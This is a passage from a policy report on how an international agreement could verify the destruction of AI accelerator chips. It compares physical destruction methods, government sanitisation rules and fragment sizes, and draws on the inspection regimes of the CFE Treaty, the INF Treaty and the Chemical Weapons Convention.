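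Inspecting only before and after destruction would not work as easily for chips. A severed tank hull can still carry its serial number, but inspectors probably could not identify chips from a heap of fragments. Unless the destruction method left a readable identifier, inspectors or their cameras would have to be present when the chips were destroyed.

A closed list of exceptions would cover chips lost in fires, museum pieces and perhaps samples that inspectors keep for comparison. Each exception should be capped at a percentage of the chips the party has to destroy, to avoid the CFE Treaty's odd result for small cuts. For the state that promised to destroy 200,000 chips, a 1.5% allowance for accidents would be 3,000 chips. If it claimed to have lost more, it would have to produce the remains or destroy other chips.

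Exports need their own rule. The owner of an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars has a much stronger reason to avoid destroying it than the owner of a surplus tank did, and a state that sold its chips abroad could rent the computing power back the same day. The parties could refuse credit for exported chips, or allow it only when the buyer is also under a ceiling. They would also have to stop either side from shipping chips out during the talks. Sales records would help by letting the parties base each side's obligation on what it held before negotiations began.

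## Physical methods for destroying a chip beyond repair

An annex modelled on the CFE protocol would have to specify how much damage is enough, based on what a skilled workshop can repair. A chip is beyond repair when restoring it would take as much time and money as making a new one. A cap on accelerators increases the damage required, because a state barred from buying new ones might pay a workshop more than the H100's release price of $34,000 to repair one.

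### What workshops can already recover

Destroying the circuit board does little harm to the processor. The processor's package is attached to the board by a grid of small solder balls. Common lead-free solder melts at about 220 °C, a temperature the package withstood in the factory. A technician can therefore melt the solder, lift the package off, replace the solder balls and mount it on another board.

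Chinese workshops move the processor from Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, to a new board with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24, so that the card can run larger AI models. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing Nvidia data-center accelerators that US export controls bar from the country, and that one company in Shenzhen handled up to 500 a month. The tools and trained people for such repairs therefore exist, but these companies mostly fix chips that failed in service, so their work is weak evidence about whether deliberately damaged chips could be repaired.

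People also recover chips from scrap. In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the American military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Many came from discarded electronics in China, where workers pulled chips off old boards, cleaned them and re-marked them. If this is profitable for ordinary chips, it would be profitable for accelerators too.

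High-bandwidth memory is harder to move because it sits inside the package on thousands of microscopic solder bumps, usually with resin filling the gaps. But SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that memory for Huawei's accelerators had reached China inside packages designed to be taken apart. Each held a cheap processor and used weak solder with a low melting point, so workers could lift the memory off. Nvidia has no reason to build its packages that way. There is no well-known case of anyone harvesting working stacks from an H100, though a state short of memory would have good reason to try.

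### Which parts have to go

A state that destroyed only the processor dies or only the memory would keep many parts it could try to rebuild from. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so a state that destroyed only the dies of 200,000 H100s could still have a million stacks, enough for 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if their design could use that generation of memory. Destroying only the memory would leave 200,000 dies, which a packaging plant might try to join to new stacks. That would be difficult, but cutting through both the dies and the memory costs little more than cutting through one of them.

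The owner can keep everything outside the chip package. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow "rendering permanently inoperable" as an alternative to destruction. Depending on the treaty's unwritten annex, this could permit methods that leave the silicon in one piece.

### Holes, cracks and cuts

A drill or punch that goes through a die breaks the wiring around the hole, usually short-circuits the power supply, and cracks the surrounding silicon, which is brittle. A hole 10 millimetres wide removes only about a tenth of an H100's die, but the processor would almost certainly never run again. The memory stacks beside it might be untouched. To hit the processor and every memory stack, a crew would need to make six accurately placed holes in an H100 and ten in a B300, which has two processor dies and eight stacks.

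**Crushing** shatters the silicon if the pressure is high and even. Uneven pressure might leave a stack near the edge intact. A broken die can also look whole from above, because the resin under the dies tends to hold the pieces in place.

An industrial shredder quickly tears boards into strips, often a few centimetres wide, and will break most large dies. But a memory stack measures only about 10 by 11 millimetres and could come through in one piece. A disintegrator solves this by using a screen to limit the size of the debris. Its knives keep cutting the pieces until they are small enough to fall through the screen's holes.

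Grinding away half of a die's thickness might leave a working processor, because the die lies face down in the package, with its transistors and wiring next to the base and plain silicon on top. Failure analysis laboratories grind away much of this silicon to examine the circuits while the chip runs. Grinding is convincing evidence of destruction only if it exposes the base under the die and under every memory stack.

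### Heat, acid and electricity

A fire burns the resin and melts the solder, but copper melts at 1,085 °C and silicon at 1,414 °C, so a die can survive in one piece, though it probably wouldn't work. Manufacturers generally keep a die below about 400 °C once its copper wiring is in place, because more heat damages the insulation between the wires. Engineers would have to test how long a die must stay at a given temperature before nobody could revive it.

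Melting down a chip in a copper smelter leaves no circuit intact. The smelter runs at roughly 1,200 to 1,300 °C, which is too cool to melt pure silicon, but the silicon dissolves in the molten copper or combines with oxygen and ends up in the slag.

Whether acid destroys a chip depends on which acid is used. Laboratories use hot fuming nitric acid to strip the plastic from a chip and expose the die, which still works afterward. A mixture of nitric and hydrofluoric acid dissolves the silicon, but hydrofluoric acid is extremely dangerous to handle.

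Electrical overstress means applying far more voltage or current to a chip than its design allows. The surge can break down the thin insulation in the transistors and melt wires. But it takes the easiest path, so it might burn out the board's regulators or the protective circuits at the edge of the die and leave most of the processor intact.

The least destructive method uses fuses on the die, which are tiny links that a controller can permanently blow. Manufacturers already use them to record settings, such as which faulty cores to switch off, and could add one that stops the whole processor from starting. The fuse would stay blown, but the chip's billions of good transistors would remain intact, as would the circuit that reads the fuse. Someone with the design files might find a way to bypass the fuse, so this method is closer to disabling a chip than to destroying it.

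A host could defeat any of these methods by feeding in dummies or diverting real chips beforehand, so they all depend on identification and custody. They differ in these other respects:

| Method | What a witness can check | How a cheat could fake or undo it | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling or punching | Number and position of the holes | Place holes so that they miss the memory | Nearly whole boards and some dust |
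| Crushing | Bent packages; broken dies only in samples that someone opens | Press too lightly in places | Flattened boards, easy to recycle |
| Shredding | Size of the strips | Pick whole memory stacks out of the scrap | Mixed scrap and dust |
| Disintegration | Screen size and the largest pieces | Fit a worn or oversized screen | Fine scrap; dust that needs filtering |
| Grinding | Bare base where the silicon was | Stop above the circuit layer | Silicon and metal dust, or slurry |
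| Smelting | Chips going in, slag and metal coming out | Hard to undo; dummies leave similar slag | Slag, reusable metal, fumes that need cleaning |
| Acid | Disappearance of the silicon | Use an acid that removes only the plastic | Toxic liquid with dissolved metals |
| Electrical overstress | A failed working test | Burn out replaceable parts, or make a live chip play dead | A whole board |
| Blown fuses | An electronic reading or a failed test | Bypass the fuse or falsify the reading | A whole board |

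Electrical methods are hard to verify because a witness can see only that a chip fails to respond, and a dead power regulator or altered software could produce the same result. They might still be useful as a first step, since disabling chips in the data center would leave thieves less to gain by stealing them in transit. But the disabled chips could no longer pass a functional test at the shredder, so the parties would have to rely entirely on chain of custody from the data center onward.

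Disintegration is probably the best single method. It breaks up every die and stack without anyone having to target them individually, and inspectors can check the result by measuring the fragments with a ruler. Smelting the debris afterwards, as recyclers already do, would remove any remaining doubt. This assessment does not consider the time and money needed to destroy a large stock of chips.

There seems to be no published trial in which engineers damaged leading accelerators by each of these methods and then tried to revive them. Such a trial would be fairly easy to arrange. As in the American missile-tag programme, the work could be split between two laboratories, with one damaging the chips and the other trying to revive them. If the second laboratory failed to revive any of 300 chips, the parties could be 95% confident that its techniques would work on fewer than 1% of chips damaged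 in the same way. The result would be weaker evidence about what a better laboratory could do ten years later.

### Rules written to destroy data

Governments already have detailed rules for destroying electronics, but most are meant to keep secrets from leaking. The best-known American guide is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced one from 2014.

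The new edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* is of little help to anyone looking for a fragment size. According to NIST's announcement, it drops the details of every technique except cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by wiping the key. For the other techniques, it refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard for clearing storage), to specifications from the National Security Agency (NSA), or to any standard their own organisation has approved.

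NIST's July 2025 draft of the *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* defines three levels of treatment, though the final text may differ. "Clear" protects data against simple recovery through the device's normal interface. "Purge" protects it against the best laboratory techniques but may leave the device reusable. "Destroy" gives the same protection as "purge" and also leaves the device unable to store data. The draft lists disintegrating, incinerating, melting, pulverising and shredding as methods of destruction.

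NIST warns in the draft that bending a device, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may only partly damage it, so that a laboratory could still read what is left. It also advises against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because data has become denser and materials harder. Neither warning transfers directly to accelerators, because a processor has to work as a whole, whereas one readable fragment of a storage chip can reveal a password. A processor fragment with a million working transistors is useless if nothing can power or control it.

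The NSA's rules are more specific. *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) required staff to break solid-state devices into particles with a nominal edge length of 2 millimetres, the source of the figure used below, using a machine the agency had evaluated. The current edition, *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), no longer gives a particle size for solid-state devices and instead requires a machine from the agency's current list that is approved for the type of device. It does give sizes for other items, including 2 millimetres for magnetic tape and 50 millimetres for the displays of old monitors.

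NSA also accepts incinerating solid-state devices above 500 °C, which is far below the melting point of silicon. For memory that loses its contents without power, it also accepts unplugging the device and waiting an hour. High-bandwidth memory and the fast memory on the processor die are both of this kind. An owner could therefore satisfy the rule for an accelerator's main memory by switching the accelerator off for an hour, and the accelerator would still compute as well as before. Any chips on the board that keep data without power would need separate treatment.

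Two of the NSA's handling rules would harm verification. Staff must remove labels before destroying a device, and should mix the debris from different devices. Both rules make it harder for a spy to learn what a fragment came from, but treaty inspectors need that same information. Inspectors would want to read every identifier first and keep each batch of debris separate until they had taken samples.

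### The Pentagon's rule on function

American demilitarization rules are closer to what a chip agreement needs because they cover equipment that someone might use again. The Department of Defense's *Defense Demilitarization* (2022) gives each item a code that determines how thoroughly its owner must destroy it. Code D requires destroying the item and its components "to prevent restoration or repair to a usable condition" and to conceal the design.

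Code C applies the same test only to an item's "key points", the features that make it sensitive. If the crew can't identify these, it must treat the whole item as code D. For an accelerator, the key points would be the dies and memory stacks. The rule also lets the owner remove and reuse key points it still needs. That makes sense for an army that wants to save spare parts, but in a chip agreement it would let a state keep the parts it had promised to give up.

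An accelerator owned by the Pentagon would probably fall under neither code. Advanced AI chips are on the Commerce Department's list of export-controlled goods, and items on that list normally get code Q. Owners must reduce code Q items to scrap outside the United States, but inside the country they must do so only for the more sensitive group of these items.

The department's methods include cutting, shredding, crushing, melting, burning and chemical treatment, and it prefers shredding for large quantities. It allows precision cutting only to make material easier to move, presumably because neat cuts are easier to rejoin. It warns that fire alone may not destroy an item fully, so staff must inspect what is left and burn it again if necessary.

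Two people sign the certificate. The first must have carried out or witnessed the work. The second, a government employee who is usually more senior, verifies it. A false signature is a felony. A treaty could copy this form with a foreign inspector as the second signatory, though the threat of prosecution at home would not deter people whose government had told them to lie.

The code D test is as open to dispute as the CFE Treaty's general rule on restoration. The Department of Defense lets a technically knowledgeable person decide how much destruction is enough, and requires complete destruction to scrap if no such person is available. Rivals would not want to let the host's engineer make that judgment. They could adopt the department's aim and add a fixed fragment size, as the NSA did in 2014.

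### How small do the pieces have to be?

An H100's die covers about 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors. The full design has 144 processor cores, though Nvidia switches some of them off so that it can sell dies with small flaws. A 2-millimetre square covers 4 square millimetres, so cutting the whole die into such squares gives 814 ÷ 4, or about 200 fragments. For other sizes, the arithmetic is as follows:

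| Edge of each square | Fragments per die | Transistors per fragment | Cores per fragment, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 814 | 0.1 billion | 0.2 |
| 2 mm | 204 | 0.4 billion | 0.7 |
| 5 mm | 33 | 2.5 billion | 4.4 |
| 10 mm | 8 | 9.8 billion | 18 |
| 20 mm | 2 | 39 billion | 71 |

A 2-millimetre fragment is about as big as a core, so a few fragments might contain a complete one. That core still could not compute, because the cache and memory that supply its instructions and data are in other pieces, as are the circuits that assign work to cores and connect the chip to a host computer. The cut also severs the wires that bring power and timing signals, and broken edges tend to short-circuit the layers of wiring.

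Reconnecting the pieces of a cut die would take too long to be practical. If the wires on one layer are parallel and spaced 100 nanometres apart, centre to centre, up to 10,000 of them cross each millimetre of a cut at right angles to them. Cutting the die into 2-millimetre squares makes about 407 millimetres of such cuts, which sever up to 4 million wires on that layer. Chip designers can rewire a prototype with a focused beam of ions, but they use this method for only a handful of connections. Even at 100 repairs a day, reconnecting 4 million wires would take about 110 years, and the die has more than ten layers.

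That margin is so large that a coarser cut would probably be enough. Breaking a die in two would stop it from working, and repairing even one long cut would mean rejoining an enormous number of wires. The memory stacks determine how large the pieces can be. With a limit of around 10 millimetres, a stack could pass through the machine undamaged, but a 5-millimetre piece is too small to contain a whole one. A 5-millimetre limit therefore looks sufficient for an H100, although it should be tested before anyone writes it into a treaty.

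Other designs could need a different size limit. AMD's MI300X spreads its computing over eight dies of about 115 square millimetres each. Cutting to 5 millimetres would break each die into four or five pieces, compared with 33 for the H100's single die. Parties that wanted one rule for every model could choose 2 millimetres and accept the slower machine, or set the limit as a fraction of the smallest die or stack in the package.

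A sieve alone can't enforce the limit on edge length, because a sliver 1.9 millimetres wide and as long as the die, about 28 millimetres, could fall end first through a 2-millimetre hole. The sliver would be as unusable as a smaller piece, but it would break the rule, and inspectors and hosts might argue about it. The annex should specify both the screen and a maximum length, with a small allowance for pieces that exceed that length.

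### What the debris can prove

The simplest check for inspectors who arrive after the destruction is to weigh the remains. If an H100's die is as thick as a standard wafer, it contains about 1.5 grams of silicon, so 200,000 of them should leave about 300 kilograms. The boards weigh far more than that, and their weight normally varies enough to hide a few missing dies. Weighing works better if the crew removes the packages from the boards before destroying the packages, but inspectors still couldn't tell by weight if blank silicon had been substituted for the processors.

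Chemical analysis can detect crude dummy chips. Modern transistors, for instance, contain traces of hafnium, which plain silicon lacks. But phone processors also contain hafnium, so finding it would not show that the debris came from accelerators.

The circuit pattern is much better evidence. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a microscope can often photograph a fragment's wiring through the back. Inspectors could compare these images with those of a genuine chip of the declared model. If 300 randomly chosen fragments all matched, that would show that nearly all the debris came from that model.

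Inspectors could also use a sample to check whether someone had removed the memory beforehand. An H100's five memory stacks cover roughly 550 square millimetres. If they stayed bonded and broke like the die, they would produce about 40% of the die and memory fragments, or around 120 in a sample of 300. If the host had kept half of the stacks, the sample would contain only about 75 memory fragments. But the layers of a stack may split apart in the machine and raise the count, so inspectors would first have to calibrate the method by destroying some complete packages.

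Identifying individual chips from debris is much less promising. The fuses that hold a die's serial number lie in one or two of its 200 fragments. A laboratory might be able to find them and read which had blown, but this would be slow and has no well-known demonstration on shredded accelerators. Printed markings on the package would survive mostly as unreadable scraps.

No test on the debris can show that a chip worked before it went into the machine. Burnt-out H100s leave the same patterns, weight and traces of metal as working ones. The host could also add debris from an earlier batch unless inspectors had controlled the pile from the start. The Department of Defense accepts an inspection of the residue in place of a witness only when the chain of custody is continuous. A chip agreement would need at least continuous custody and a test before destruction to show that the chips work.

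More thorough methods of destruction leave inspectors less to examine. Slag from a smelter, powder from a grinder, and liquid from an acid bath contain no circuit patterns. The parties could destroy the chips thoroughly and still give inspectors evidence to examine by cutting the packages into small fragments, letting inspectors take samples, and then smelting the rest.

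## Witnessed elimination and replacement: the INF Treaty

Inspectors have to be there before the shredder starts, because debris can't show whether a chip worked. The INF Treaty, unlike the CFE Treaty, required inspectors to be present. According to a history of the American inspection agency published by the Federation of American Scientists, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could destroy a missile or launcher without the other side's inspectors there.

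The two treaties also differed on replacement. The CFE Treaty let an army buy new tanks as long as it stayed under its ceiling. The INF Treaty required each party to eliminate its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles and "not have such systems thereafter" (Los Angeles Times, 1987), so someone had to keep checking that the factories had stopped making them.

### How the two sides destroyed a missile

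Each side listed its missiles, launchers and sites as of 1 November 1987 and updated the list after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that the Soviet total rose from 1,836 missiles to 1,846 between the two lists, while the American total fell from 859 to 846. Inspectors checked the lists at the declared sites for 60 days that summer. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019) counts 114 American inspections covering 129 sites, and 31 Soviet inspections. Together the teams recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other listed items.

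One team from each side also weighed and measured an example of every type of missile. Roland Lajoie, the American general who ran the agency, recalls in *The INF Treaty* that Soviet officials first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, saying it became unstable outside. They eventually took it out, separated its two stages and let the Americans weigh them on American scales. Later inspectors compared each missile with these measurements. Chip inspectors would need a similar reference for custom processors that they can't buy.

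The SS-20 was a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads, and the one that most worried NATO. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) and the related inspection rules, its destruction went as follows:

1. The Soviet Union gave at least 30 days' notice of the site and the expected dates.
2. The United States announced its team, of up to 20 inspectors, at least 72 hours before it arrived.
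3. Before the missile reached the site, its owner could take out the nuclear device and the guidance elements.
4. Immediately before the destruction, an inspector confirmed the type and number of missiles, and could look inside the canisters.
5. The crew blew up the missile in its canister or burned its stages, then burned, crushed or blew up any fuel, nozzles and casings that were left.
6. The crew crushed the front section, including the cones that would have carried the warheads back through the atmosphere.
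7. The inspectors checked the remains, and their team leader and a Soviet representative signed a written confirmation.

The treaty set separate rules for eliminating launchers. Crews had to cut the chassis of an American Pershing II launcher into two roughly equal pieces. On a Soviet SS-20 launcher, they had to cut up the lifting mechanism and the levelling supports but remove only 0.78 metres from the back of the chassis, so most of the heavy truck remained.

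The inspectors had good access. At the first elimination Lajoie attended, in August 1988, several of them stepped inside a missile canister to get out of the rain. But nobody tested whether the missiles worked, because neither side could keep any missiles of this class and so gained nothing by presenting a broken one. Under a deal to destroy only some of each side's chips, a side could gain by presenting broken ones.

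The protocol also let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them during the first six months. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s, and Lajoie reports that every launch went off on time. Launching was the treaty's only elimination method that showed the missiles had worked. To stop a party from using the launches as weapons tests, the protocol banned collecting data from them, apart from unencrypted signals needed for safety. Missile stages that crews burned on the ground could not carry measuring instruments either.

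Inspectors had two hours after a visit to hand over a report in English and Russian. If something was unclear, they could ask the host to photograph it with the inspectors' own instant camera, and each side kept a print. Richter notes that the report had to be factual and that inspectors could not judge the other side's compliance with the treaty, which was left to governments. A destruction certificate for chips could follow the same rule. It would state that 1,000 listed accelerators passed a functional test and that their fragments went through a 5-millimetre screen, but not whether the state had declared all its chips.

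### The results

By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles. The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections* and other chapters of the same history.

| Missile | Owner | Number | Usual method | Last one destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | Explosion; 72 by launching | May 1991 |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 718 | Explosion | July 1989 |
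| SS-23 | Soviet Union | 239 | Explosion | October 1989 |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet Union | 155 | Cutting | May 1990 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 80 | Cutting | By mid-1989 |
| BGM-109G cruise missile | United States | 443 | Cutting | May 1991 |
| Pershing II | United States | 234 | Burning and crushing | May 1991 |
| Pershing IA | United States | 169 | Burning and crushing | July 1989 |

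According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency's director said at the last SS-20 elimination that American inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet inspectors more than 230. The agency later counted 452 American inspections and 270 foreign teams that it had escorted.

The United States sent 129 teams to watch eliminations, or about one for every 14 Soviet missiles. If 129 visits had to cover 200,000 chips, each would cover about 1,550, which inspectors could check in under three hours at the testing rate assumed earlier. The number of chips would not be much of an obstacle, though 1,550 chips are far easier to mix up than 14 missiles.

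The two sides did not destroy equal numbers of missiles in each phase. An SS-20 carried three warheads and a Pershing II only one, so the treaty set its main interim limit in warheads. After 29 months, the longer-range missiles that each side still had on deployed launchers could carry no more than 171 warheads, the number carried by 57 SS-20s. Parties to a chip agreement could similarly set their interim limits in H100-equivalents. If the limits counted chips, one party might shred its old chips first and keep a large lead in computing power until the final month.

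### What the owners kept

The INF Treaty required the destruction of missiles but, as Richter confirms, had no provisions for counting or dismantling warheads. The United States put the first Pershings' warheads and guidance systems into storage before burning the missiles in Texas in September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Destroys 1st Nuclear Missiles*. It later rebuilt Pershing II warheads as bombs for aircraft.

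The agreement was worth having despite what looks like a large loophole. The two sides wanted to eliminate mobile missiles that could hit targets across Europe with very little warning, and a warhead in a bunker can't do that. A state that wanted the capability back would have had to build new missiles. For chips, the equivalent question is how much of the lost capability an owner could quickly rebuild from the parts it keeps.

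Keeping the memory would help a state with spare dies a great deal, because it could use the old stacks to complete other accelerators. If its factories also kept making dies, letting it keep the memory would leave the agreement with almost no effect.

It is less clear whether networking equipment should be destroyed. Switches and cables don't run AI models, but a state that kept them could put replacement chips to work sooner. The INF Treaty covered supporting equipment as well as missiles. The two countries had to destroy the 1,114 launchers they declared, and even had to blow up or dig out the foundations of some missile shelters. Destroying launchers also makes any hidden missiles less useful, just as hidden accelerators are less useful without the servers and fast links they need to work together on a large model. Destroying ordinary network switches would achieve little, since every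 data center has them, but the list of equipment to destroy could reasonably include the specialised switches in Nvidia's racks.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the closest counterpart to the warheads. They are valuable and dangerous, and destroying chips leaves them untouched. Because they are files, a state could delete them in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

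How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the parties want to slow the training of more powerful models, keeping old weights does little harm. If they want to limit how many AI agents each side can run, weights are useless without chips to run them on. But destroying chips is very unlikely to eliminate a particular dangerous model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of four B300s, so a state could destroy 99% of its accelerators and still run it.

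### Watching the factory gate

Ending production was harder to verify than destroying missiles, because the Soviet Union wanted to keep making the SS-25, which resembled the SS-20. The treaty allowed the SS-25 because it was an intercontinental missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, its first stage was physically similar to the SS-20's. The canisters and railcars also looked alike. The most useful difference was in the second stage, which was 3.07 metres long on the SS-25 and 2.87 metres on the SS-20. Workers at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, had assembled SS-20s and were still assembling SS-25s.

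The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live outside the Votkinsk plant for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check traffic at the exits around the clock but could not go inside. All vehicles big enough to hold an SS-20 had to leave through one main gate. The Soviet side declared what each contained, and the Americans measured it, weighed it if necessary, and entered the missile railcars. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

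Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had produced Pershing II rocket motors. They could inspect any load leaving the plant that was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The United States made no permitted missile that could be mistaken for a Pershing, but accepted the arrangement for reciprocity.

The Americans worried that the plant might hide an SS-20 inside a sleeve made to look like an SS-25, which Lajoie calls "a missile inside of a missile". Suppose a share *f* of the missiles leaving Votkinsk were fakes, and inspectors chose canisters at random and recognised every fake they opened. The chance of finding no fakes in a year's eight openings is (1 − *f*)⁸. If a tenth of the missiles were fakes, they would have a 57% chance of finding one within a year and an 81% chance within two. In practice their chances were worse, because it was difficult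 to see past the third stage. The Americans wanted to X-ray every missile instead.

### The quarrel over the X-ray machine

CargoScan, the American X-ray machine, measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage through the wall of its railcar. American technicians installed the last parts in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the safety procedures, the joint operating rules and how the Americans would store the tapes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They may also have worried about what else the X-rays would reveal about their newest intercontinental missile.

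On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. They agreed to keep the car in a building in the American compound, under constant observation, while their governments discussed the dispute. On 9 March plant officials said they were taking the car away. The Americans photographed it and had the canister opened so they could look inside. Two more missile cars left that day without being scanned, over American objections.

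Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) thought this was the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then. The US government was already dissatisfied with the Soviet explanation of a separate matter involving missiles held by East Germany. Several allies on both sides owned missiles of the banned types, and the treaty did not cover them.

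Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without limiting what the machine could measure. It was running by the end of March, so the best check on production began nearly two years after the treaty took effect. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concludes that settling disputes like this often depends more on politics than on technology. That fits Votkinsk, where both governments wanted the treaty to survive and technicians found a compromise within a week.

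The treaty also made such compromises easier to adopt. Its last provisions let the two governments agree on measures to make the procedures work better without treating them as amendments, which would have needed ratification. In December 1989 they used this power to rewrite much of the detail on gate inspections. A chip agreement would need this power more because AI changes quickly. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that the 1997 chemical weapons protocols still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

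### What a chip factory's gate would need

The rule about large vehicles let inspectors ignore most of the traffic at Votkinsk and Magna. Accelerators are so small that inspectors at a chip factory would have to search every van, and perhaps every bag. Measurements and X-rays would also do little to distinguish chips that look alike. Nvidia made its H20 largely by switching off parts of the processor used in the H100. If an agreement allowed one and banned the other, inspectors would have to run sample chips to tell them apart.

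If the parties limited production instead of banning certain models, inspectors would mainly have to count. At the growth rate described below, a world stock of about 30 million H100-equivalents implies that about 29 million more are added each year. If B300s supplied all of this new capacity, about 34,000 packages would leave the factories each day, enough to fill nearly 500 of Nvidia's 72-package racks. Inspectors could register and seal crates at that rate, and test a random sample.

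The best place to do this is the plant that joins the dies to their memory, because a checkpoint at the factory that makes the dies would miss those already in storage, such as Huawei's reported stockpile. But most of the relevant plants are in Taiwan, which complicates inspections by the United States and China.

The INF Treaty is a partial precedent for inspections in third countries. American INF missiles were stationed in five European countries, and Washington needed each country's consent before Soviet inspectors could visit. Taiwan would find it much harder to admit Chinese inspectors, because Beijing claims the island. Inspectors from an international body might be more acceptable. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspect each other directly in 95% of bilateral cases, but that nearly half of multilateral cases use an institution's inspectors.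 They recommend a new institution for AI.

Monitoring at Votkinsk also covered only one plant. Lajoie doubted that the Soviet Union would cheat at the one place where 30 Americans lived permanently, and he considered satellites and other national means far more important for watching the rest of the country. Secret production would be harder for leading processors than for missiles, because a factory would cost billions of dollars and need machines that very few companies can make.

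### How soon new chips would replace the old ones

If factories kept producing chips without limit, the effect of a one-off reduction would soon disappear. If the world's stock *S* grows by a factor *g* each year, new chips arrive at a rate of *S* × ln *g* per year, ignoring those that owners retire. For the 2.6-fold growth that Li measured, ln *g* is about 0.96, so a year's output at the current rate nearly equals the whole existing stock.

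If the parties destroy a share *d* of the stock and output then stays constant, replacing that share takes *d*/ln *g* years. If output keeps growing as before, it takes ln(1 + *d*)/ln *g* years.

| Share destroyed | Output stays at the current rate | Output keeps growing | Output falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 months | 2.3 months | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 6.3 months | 5.1 months | 5.2 years |
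| 90% | 11.3 months | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |

These times depend on how fast the stock grows, not on its size, so they hold even if estimates of the total are far off. If the stock only doubled each year, replacing half of it at a constant rate of output would take 8.7 months instead of 6.3.

Individual countries can also differ greatly from the world average. If China promised to destroy 200,000 Huawei chips, the time needed to replace them would depend on which estimate of Huawei's production was right. Huawei could replace them in three months at the rate SemiAnalysis projected for 2025, but would need at least a year at the American official's much lower figure. The other party could therefore watch every chip being destroyed and still not know within a factor of four how long the reduction would last.

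Limiting production prolongs a reduction in chips far more than destroying a larger share of them does. At the current production rate, destroying 90% of the chips instead of 50% makes the reduction last five months longer. If production is cut to a tenth of that rate, even a 50% reduction lasts more than five years.

### The treaty's end

The INF inspections ended in 2001, after the planned 13 years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. The missile was the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. Russia replied that the missile's range was shorter than Washington claimed and that the treaty therefore allowed it. In December 2018 Russia said it would not let the United States inspect the missile, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018).

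Russia objected to American armed drones, first arguing in 2001 that they met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile (Stefanovich, 2020). It also objected to an American target missile called Hera.

Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, it and Russia both suspended their participation, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

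Baker counts INF verification among the systems with no known major failure, because the United States detected the banned missile. It had no inspectors on site, so it must have detected the missile through intelligence. But Russia did not give up the missile after it was detected, and the United States responded by leaving the treaty.

The INF Treaty dispute was about a new missile. There is no public evidence that either side restored any of the 2,692 missiles destroyed under the treaty. Russia had to design and test a replacement, and American intelligence could detect that work. A state that broke an agreement on AI chips would have less to do if its factories were still making permitted accelerators. It could make more of them or switch to a faster model it had already designed.

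Chips also age much faster than missiles. An SS-20 built in 1980 would still have been dangerous in 2001, but an accelerator destroyed at the start of a 13-year agreement would have been nearly worthless by the end anyway. Well before then, almost all of the agreement's effect would come from limiting production, so inspectors would have to stay at the factory gates for as long as the parties wanted the reduction to last.

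## Destruction under continuous monitoring: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors from the OPCW worked inside the plants that destroyed chemical weapons, whereas American inspectors at Votkinsk lived outside the factory and could not go in. The OPCW inspectors were normally present around the clock for as long as a plant ran, which was years at some plants. This makes the Chemical Weapons Convention the best precedent for destruction on an industrial scale, where progress depends on daily output, breakdowns and permits.

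### A rule about the result

The Convention defines destruction by its outcome. The treaty text in the OPCW's *A. Declarations* requires a process that converts chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons and leaves shells and other devices unusable. Each state chooses its own method, but it may not dump the weapons in water, bury them on land or burn them in open pits. The OPCW says these three methods have a high ecological impact. Burial would also be poor evidence of destruction, because the owner could dig the weapons up again.

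The permitted methods use either heat or neutralisation. Some plants use incinerators or chambers where the shells explode. Others neutralise the agent (the toxic chemical in the weapon) by mixing it with hot water or a caustic solution, and then treat the resulting liquid.

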